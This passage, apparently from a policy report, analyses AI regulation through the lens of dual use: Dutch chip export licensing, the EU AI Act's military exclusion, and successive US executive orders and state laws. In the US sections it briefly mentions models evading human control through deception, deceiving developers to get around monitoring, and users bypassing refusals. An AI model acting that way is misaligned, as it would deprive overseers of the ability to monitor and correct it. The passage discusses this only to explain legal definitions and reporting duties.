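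That brought in ASML's NXT:2000i and its successors. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i remained under American licensing until 6 September 2024, when the Dutch government extended its own rule to them, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The current Dutch entry for such machines covers alignment errors above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government stressed that officials would judge each application separately and that this was "not an export ban". But under American pressure, it has never allowed ASML to ship its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to Chinese customers, according to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024).

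ASML also needs a licence to send spare parts and software updates for restricted models already in Chinese factories, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China Dutch government says*. This gives the Dutch government some influence long after a sale. On 1 April 2025 it added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its licensing rules, according to its *Klever* (2025).

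Part of the Dutch list moved to the EU's common list on 15 November 2025, apparently including the most accurate immersion machines. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) kept the less accurate ones under national control. The regulation also covers equipment that makes a restricted machine process at least 1 per cent more wafers an hour.

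These rules specify who must apply, for which object and to whom. Like the American rule on imagery software, they contain no alignment requirement.

The licensing is in tension with the council's conclusion from history that attempts to keep a system technology at home tend to fail. The two can be reconciled, because refusing a machine to a foreign army is different from trying to keep all of AI inside the Netherlands. The government's interest in these machines also goes beyond security. In May 2025 the Dutch government (2025) described ASML's know-how as a "control point", a part of the chip supply chain in which the country leads the world, and wanted more such points so that the Netherlands would depend less on others.

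The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and further restrict servicing (Bits&Chips, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). In early December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill extremely reckless, according to China's state news agency (Xinhua, 2026, *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions*). Congress could pass it that month as part of the annual defence legislation. Sjoerdsma shares the American concern about sensitive technology, so the two governments agree that the machines are dual-use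 goods but disagree about how much to restrict and which of them should decide.

### Strategies in other countries

More than 60 countries had published AI strategies by the time of the council's report. Many chose priority fields, which the Dutch cabinet declined to do. France chose four in 2018, including defence and security, so even its general AI strategy had a military part. Germany tied its strategy to industry. In its High-Tech Agenda of July 2025, it set a target for AI to generate a tenth of economic output by 2030, treating AI much as economists treat a general-purpose technology.

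Japan has come closer to the council's idea of political coordination. Its AI promotion law of May 2025 created a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no penalties for those that do not. South Korea combined promotion with firmer duties. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, companies that supply "high-impact" AI for fields such as health care and lending must manage risks and provide human oversight. The act excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

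The United Kingdom pursues growth and security through separate institutions. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is largely about computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and on 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The institute's remit narrowed when it was renamed. It would concentrate on AI's use in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, which it runs with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. This was partly true, because it continued to test models for dangerous abilities and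 to study how people might lose control of them. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

The word "security" brought the institute's language closer to that of weapons and export control, but the change imposed no new duties on companies. Developers gave the institute access to their models voluntarily both before and after February 2025, and they could still legally release a model that did badly in a test. The change probably mattered most to people worried about biased systems, who could no longer expect much help from the institute.

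### The wording of national strategies

Strategies also influence policy through how they portray AI. *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compares how governments write about civilian and military AI. It consists of five papers, several of them co-authored, on the civilian AI strategies and military position papers of the United States, China, France and Germany. Not every paper covers all four countries, and one compares American and Chinese military strategies.

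Bareis read and interpreted the texts instead of counting words. He looked for "sociotechnical imaginaries", the pictures of a desirable future society that a government attaches to a technology, and for the national hopes and fears expressed in each document. This method can show how a government justifies its plans, but not how much the wording influenced later laws or budgets. Another reader might also interpret some passages differently.

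Bareis found that the strategy documents mix sober policy with grand promises, so that governments act as both regulators and "epic storytellers". The documents tend to present AI as an unstoppable force that a country must either harness or be overwhelmed by, and each attaches its own national ambitions to it. He concluded that researchers have paid too little attention to how governments use hype to narrow the futures the public considers. The WRR similarly objected that the idea of an "AI race" wrongly suggests that all countries are running towards the same goal and that only one can benefit.

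The military papers show most clearly how wording can affect states' duties. In 2018 Germany told the UN weapons talks that "the ability to learn and develop self-awareness" was an indispensable attribute of an autonomous weapon. A treaty with that definition would have covered no existing weapon, because none has self-awareness. Russia complained in the same year that the discussions were "divorced from reality" because no such weapons were in operation. Bareis attributes the confusion partly to officials' poor understanding of AI and partly to strategy. Whatever the motive, a state that defines autonomous weapons by abilities no weapon has is left with no reason to accept limits on the weapons it is building.

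### Does the category oblige anyone?

The obvious objection to "system technology" is that the term covers so much that it obliges no one in particular to act. A legal duty needs someone to carry it out, an event that triggers it and an authority that enforces it. In the Dutch chip rule, these are the exporter, the shipment and the minister. The WRR's term specifies none of them, and the council itself wrote that no single ministry or authority could take responsibility for AI. Because the task is shared, each office can reasonably wait for another to start.

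The Dutch case partly supports the objection. The cabinet could endorse the label without committing itself to any of the recommendations, then decide on each one separately. It rejected those that would have constrained it most, such as choosing priority sectors and putting a committee of ministers in charge.

The council's best answer is in its history of cars and electricity, where legislators placed duties on particular groups such as drivers and electricians. A broad category can prompt a government to look for such groups, including some that export officials would not think of, like a municipal office that uses an algorithm to look for benefit fraud. The user licence and the compulsory feedback were attempts to assign duties in this way. If the cabinet had turned them into binding rules of its own, certain people would have had to prove their competence and certain offices would have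 had to find out whether their systems worked.

Most of the binding rules came from the EU. The largest gap is in defence, where the council described military AI at some length but did not propose who should test it, and the cabinet referred the subject to its policy on weapons.

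## The European Union: civilian product rules with a military exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly as a product. It works much like the EU's safety rules for toys and lifts, under which a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act covers AI in schools, banks, courts and factories, which brings it close to the Dutch idea of a system technology, but the Act also imposes legal duties. It excludes purely military use.

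### Sorting systems by use

The final text, which the Council of the European Union adopted jointly with the European Parliament, sorts AI systems mostly by what people use them for. It bans some practices, such as building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet. It allows "high-risk" systems if they meet detailed requirements. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face almost no requirements.

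A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, may treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system does only a minor task, such as preparing files for a human assessor. The provider must then document that judgment and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for this exception.

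The legal requirements for a system depend largely on its "intended purpose", which the provider defines in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two products containing the same model can therefore be subject to quite different requirements.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Before selling a high-risk system, providers must test it against measures and thresholds they set in advance to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. The system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. It must also withstand faults and attacks, including poisoned training data and images altered to fool it, such as the school bus that worries weapons reviewers.

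Besides these alignment requirements, the Act requires providers to design the system for human oversight. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone at a distance from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border guards.

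The requirements are less strict than they sound. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" accuracy and leaves such details largely to technical standards. In seven of the eight Annex III fields, providers assess their own systems. In biometrics, a provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied the relevant standards. Authorities can demand the paperwork later, but by then the system may have been in use for years.

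### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

The models behind chatbots have no single intended purpose, so the Act has separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51, EU AI Act* presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. This is a tenth of the general threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

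An AI chip might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 29 days:

10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

The 100,000-chip clusters that are normal in 2026 would reach the threshold in only about three days. The threshold therefore covers far more models than it did when negotiators agreed on it in 2023, and the Commission has to amend it when necessary to keep up with the technology. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risks even if it used less computing power.

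Providers of general-purpose models generally have to write technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. If a model has systemic risk, the provider must also:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

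According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, these risks include help with chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can run its own evaluations and have a model restricted or recalled. But the Act sets no score that a model must reach, so much depends on how the AI Office judges a provider's evidence.

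Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, doubt that models are a good target for regulation and would rather regulate uses and their effects. They argue that a hiring tool and a generator of children's stories may share a model but have almost no risks in common. A rule for the model must therefore rely on technical properties such as training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor indicators of harm. General-purpose models are also difficult to evaluate. Testers can compare a hiring tool's predictions with known outcomes, but benchmark questions for a general-purpose model often bear little resemblance to what people do with it.

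Compute is a crude measure, but the Act uses it only to decide which providers must examine their models more closely. The objection about evaluation is more serious, because the heaviest duties depend on it. Still, rules based on use would miss some of the worst risks, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, because no provider would declare that as the intended purpose.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

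The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The rules for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but technical standards were late and many governments were slow to set up enforcement authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the high-risk rules by 16 and 12 months respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

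| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions, including fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material; a duty to mark AI-generated content for generators already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in the Annex III fields |
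| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In December 2026, providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Even after the new dates, a company can keep selling an older type of system that does not meet these requirements, as long as it sold at least one unit before the relevant date and does not significantly change the design.

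The new ban on sexual images contains one of the Act's most specific alignment requirements. It covers image generators made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. The European Union suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse such requests and filtering its output.

### Article 2(3): wording and history

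The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" but did not mention national security. Member states wanted a wider exclusion, and the Council's position of 6 December 2022 added defence and national security, covered private companies as well as state bodies, and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament kept the Commission's narrower wording in its position of 14 June 2023. The two sides reached a deal on 9 December 2023, according to European Sources Online, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

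The final text mostly gave the member states what they wanted, although the word "exclusively" returned. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems sold, put into service or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or ...", "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The exclusion therefore covers private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes, such as when a European army buys image analysis from a service abroad. The Omnibus changed other parts of Article 2 but not this exclusion.

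Recital 24 of the AI Act bases the exclusion partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military and defence purposes, the recital also describes public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework", particularly for the use of lethal force.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models. The drafters knew the difference, because the exclusion for scientific research in the same article names both. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market therefore still has to evaluate it, even if an army is among the customers. It is less clear whether the duties for models apply if the company builds one only for a single army. The wording suggests that they could, but a government would surely object on national security grounds.

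### One vision model, four situations

Suppose a European company makes a vision model that detects people in camera images. The model performs a single task, so the rules for general-purpose models do not apply.

If a factory uses the model to guide a camera that looks for scratched paint and ignores people, the system is not high-risk. The Omnibus clarified that quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety function. If the model stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close, it is a safety component, and it is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment. The requirements for such machines will now come through the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add rules that match the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. If the factory uses the cameras to monitor and evaluate its workers' performance, the system falls under the employment heading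 of Annex III, whose requirements apply from December 2027.

The Act does not apply to a model sold only to an army, whether the army uses it to guard the gate of a base or to aim a gun. The Act does not require the company to test the model, keep records or provide a stop button, and its bans do not apply either. If the model is part of a weapon, it should still get an Article 36 review.

A product sold to both the army and civilian customers is not exclusively military, so the company must meet whatever requirements apply to the product's civilian purposes. The army's own use remains outside the Act. The army may well get a better-tested product, but the tests will have covered civilian tasks, such as detecting a worker beside a robot. They are little guide to whether the model can distinguish a soldier from a farmer at 800 metres.

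In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou expects that suppliers with both civilian and military customers will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This seems too strong, because an army can buy the compliant version. A second version makes sense only if the army wants something that the civilian rules forbid or make too expensive.

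Recital 24 brings a military system into the Act's scope once someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily, and makes the new user responsible for compliance. If the police only use the system to count people in a crowd, they will probably have little to do to comply. If they add software that matches faces against a list of suspects, the system becomes high-risk. Live face matching in public spaces is banned except to find certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in serious crimes. National law must also permit it, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand.

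The police might find it hard to show that such a system complies, because they would need technical documentation and test results that the company never had to produce for the army. In an emergency they could start using a high-risk system and ask for authorisation afterwards, but they would have to stop if the authority refused.

### The Dual-Use Regulation

The AI Act applies to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there. If a company sells its model only to a police force outside Europe, the EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) is the more relevant law.

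Annex I of that regulation sorts controlled items into ten categories, including nuclear materials, electronics, computers, information security, sensors and lasers, and aerospace. No entry covers trained AI models as such. One old entry covers "neural computers", which are machines built to imitate neurons, but not the weights of a neural network on ordinary chips. A model can still need a licence if its developer specially designed it for listed equipment, such as certain drones. The list generally does not control software already in the public domain, which seems to include openly published weights.

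Two of the regulation's catch-all controls could apply to an unlisted model. Article 4 covers exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in countries under an arms embargo, to certain military uses. Article 5, added in 2021, covers unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn it that the items may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

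The company's model for detecting people would probably not qualify, because it was not designed for covert surveillance. A version that searches stored video for particular faces might qualify. Under Commission guidelines from October 2024, facial recognition can fall under the definition but does not automatically.

Article 5 of the Dual-Use Regulation unusually makes human rights a consideration in export control, but it contains no alignment requirement. An accurate surveillance tool may in any case be worse for a dissident than one that often makes mistakes. The AI Act bans the sale of systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but only on the EU market. A European company could apparently still export such a system, unless the Dual-Use Regulation or another law prohibited it.

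### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty obliges its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its Article 3 treats defence and security separately:

| | AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
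|---|---|---|
| Defence | Excludes systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes | Excludes all "matters relating to national defence" |
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | Lets states choose not to apply the treaty, provided that they respect international law, including human rights law, and their democratic institutions |

The convention's defence exclusion is wider than the AI Act's, since it has no equivalent of "exclusively". It follows from the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's work. The convention is stricter on national security, because its exception carries conditions that the AI Act's exclusion lacks. Vogiatzoglou, writing on Verfassungsblog, still finds the security exception hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national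 security. States that use the exception remain bound by the European Convention.

### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Much of the criticism concerns the term "national security", for which member states have no common definition. Groups including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum fear that governments will stretch it to cover ordinary policing or border control. In a 2020 case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished national security from public security by how serious and specific a threat is. This distinction is difficult to apply to software because a developer cannot know at the time of sale how serious a future threat will be.

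Critics base their main legal argument on the same ruling. The court held that national security exempts governments from EU law only when they act entirely by themselves. If they require private companies to take part, for example by handing over customers' data, EU rules apply. Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this because it also exempts private entities. A government could answer that the court was interpreting older data laws, and that legislators may decide what a new law covers. The question remains open until a case reaches the court. Data protection law will still cover many security systems, because companies often collected the personal data originally.

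Defenders of the exclusion have a stronger case on military AI. EU governments never gave the Union general control over their armed forces, and the laws of war already govern attacks. A rule written for recruitment software would also fit a missile defence system badly, because a person may have only seconds to intervene.

That answer works better for weapons than for other military software. A system that ranks recruits, schedules aircraft repairs or sorts wounded soldiers for treatment is not a weapon, so an Article 36 review would probably not cover it. From December 2027, a hospital or private employer using similar software would have to meet the high-risk requirements, but an army would have to do so only if its own government required it. National governments could easily close much of this gap by writing the Act's tests into their defence contracts, and Article 2(3) does not prevent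 this.

The EU already attaches one such condition to its own money. The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, cannot finance lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control, although it may fund defences against them. The condition does not apply when a member state pays for such a weapon from its own budget.

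## The United States: the rise and removal of the “dual-use foundation model”

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Its first general duties for companies that build large AI models came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order created a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model", and directed the Department of Commerce to make companies report on such models. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Some of its duties ended with the revocation, while others came back as voluntary programmes, state laws or bills in Congress.

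### The definition, clause by clause

A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, like the models behind chatbots. The order called one "dual-use" if it met all of these conditions:

| Wording of the order | What it covers |
|---|---|
| "trained on broad data" | Leaves out narrow models, such as one that only finds vehicles in satellite images |
| "generally uses self-supervision" | The model learns by predicting parts of its own data, such as the next word, so nobody has to label examples. "Generally" leaves room for other methods |
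| "at least tens of billions of parameters" | Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, including the weights. The order sets no exact minimum |
| "applicable across a wide range of contexts" | Leaves out large models with a single use |
| "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at seriously risky tasks | Includes abilities that someone could bring out later, for example with a little extra training |

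The risky tasks are those that threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might automatically find and exploit software weaknesses across many targets. Or it might escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last example is unusual in a law about security because it does not require a malicious user. A model that misbehaves on its own is the central worry of alignment research.

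Under the definition's final sentence, a model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities. A chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents could still qualify. This was sensible, since users often find ways around refusals, and anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away.

All of this makes the model the regulated object, whereas the AI Act mostly regulates systems according to their intended purpose. The order's meaning of "dual-use" is also closer to the newspaper sense, a potential for disaster, than to the export-control sense of civilian and military use. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, keeps to the traditional export-control sense in *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), and argues that foundation models make the two uses unusually hard to tell apart because adapting a model from one to the other costs so little. A model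 trained for medical diagnosis could help to sort wounded soldiers, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Neither ability would obviously have met the order's definition, because neither poses a serious risk of the kind it describes, but a purely civilian model that deceived its operators could have met it.

The minimum size is the weakest part of the definition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models under the order, noted that AI researchers often speak of foundation models without a minimum size, and that not all of these models have dual-use abilities. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer parameters, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed minimum and outside the definition.

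### The 10^26 threshold

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, and set temporary ones until that happened:

- for most models, more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations
- for a computing cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, with fast connections between the machines.

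Engineers estimate training compute with a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens:

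6 × (1 × 10^12) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well short of the threshold, although the model was among the best open-weight models of its day. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 238 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more text than developers normally use.

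Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the approximation should count only those. It leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. Developers now devote substantial resources to these stages, and the order did not explain how to count them.

In 2023 the threshold was above the training compute of every model for which that figure was publicly known, so it was aimed at the next generation. It did not stay above all such models for long. At the chip speed used above for the EU's threshold, a cluster of 100,000 chips passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations a second, the same cluster also exactly meets the order's test for clusters.

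The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model trained on DNA or proteins could help someone design a pathogen. A model with 7 billion parameters would have reached it after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens. Such a model was too small for the definition, which required tens of billions of parameters, but the temporary rule applied to "any model" above the threshold. Conversely, a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have met the definition without triggering a report.

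### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed a law on AI models, so Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies. His order justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the same law against the AI company Anthropic.

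Companies that were developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or intended to, had to report:

1. their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
3. the results of red-team tests, a form of adversarial testing, and what the company had done about the problems.

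Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each one. The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used for hacking.

The tests in the third report came closest to an alignment requirement. NIST, the federal standards institute, was to write guidance on them. Until it did, companies had to disclose any tests they had run on biological weapons, software attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. But a company that had run no such tests had little to disclose. These were rather light oversight duties, since the order set no minimum score and gave officials no power to stop the release of a model that did badly.

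The Defense Production Act was also a questionable basis for the duty to report. The Act exists mainly to make sure the armed forces can get what they need, and asking a company how its chatbot performs in a test on pathogens stretches that purpose. The more practical problem was that a president had created the duty without Congress, so the next one could remove it the same way. The White House said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to demand reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reporting, but Biden left office before it was final.

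### What happened to each duty

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, a list of rescissions. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and called for a new plan within 180 days.

| Duty in the 2023 order | After January 2025 |
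|---|---|
| Report training plans and their security | Ended |
| Report who holds the weights and how they protect them | Federal duty ended; California makes large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| Report red-team results | Voluntary at federal level; California requires published summaries of risk assessments |
| Report large computing clusters | Ended |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers' training runs | The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in January 2024 but not adopted it |
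| NIST writes guidance for developers | Guidance from 2024 remained available and had always been voluntary |

Testing continued because it did not depend on the order's reporting duty. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. The American centre became the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and focused on hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publishing results or cover every leading company.

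America's AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that hold back American AI. This is accurate but incomplete. The plan also included evaluations of leading models for national security risks, which the renamed centre would carry out with the models' developers, and it supported research into how models work and how to control them. All of these were instructions or suggestions to government agencies, so a developer could ignore the plan without breaking the law.

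### California and New York

State legislators took up part of what the federal government had dropped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, kept the order's 10^26 threshold and specified that later training counts towards it, which the order had left unclear. The act uses the terms "frontier models" and "catastrophic risk" instead of "dual-use".

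The California law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a summary of their assessments when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California thus turned the order's example of a model that evades human control into something a company must report.

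The duty to follow the published framework, enforced by fines of up to $1 million per violation, comes close to an alignment requirement. But the company writes the framework itself, and a vague one is easier to follow than a precise one. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Trump administration has tried to stop such laws. Some Republicans in Congress first tried and failed to attach a moratorium on state AI laws to must-pass bills. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order directs the Justice Department, the Commerce Department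 and other agencies to act against state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies have to persuade a court or find another way to put pressure on states, such as federal money.

### "Covered frontier models"

By the summer of 2026 the administration wanted to see the strongest models before release after all. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI.

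The order replaces training compute with a direct measure of a model's hacking abilities. Agencies were to develop classified tests of these abilities and set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

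Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it. But officials can only test a model that already exists, while a compute threshold can be applied to a training plan. Outsiders cannot judge a secret threshold, and companies learn only what officials choose to share about the assessments. The category is also much narrower than Biden's. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or one that deceived its developers, unless the model was also good at hacking.

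The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to AI security. It also observes that the order treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools, much as the Wassenaar Arrangement treats sensors and lasers. The idea of dual use thus returned 16 months after the revocation, but without a duty to report. The research service warns that the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

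Developers may have less choice in practice than the order gives them. The research service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. That gives Anthropic's competitors good reason to volunteer.

Trump's national security directive of 5 June, NSPM-11, contains something like an alignment requirement. National security agencies must ensure that the AI systems they adopt are designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The requirement does not cover what companies sell to everyone else.

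### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". In most technical writing, superintelligence means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order applies the term to all AI, including spam filters. It uses the definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, as Biden's 2023 order did. That definition covers roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

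The order gives AI a new label without reclassifying it. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the Washington law firm Wiley. The order could still lead to legal change, because it requires the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the deadline as 60 days, which ran out on 28 November. Congress would have to enact any such definition, and a careless one could change which products many other laws cover.

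The change in terms has mostly caused confusion so far. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the websites of several departments. The State Department, for example, calls a supply-chain initiative its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then refers to "AI" four times further down the page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Wiley's lawyers expect some trouble for companies if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards.

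### The White House Accord

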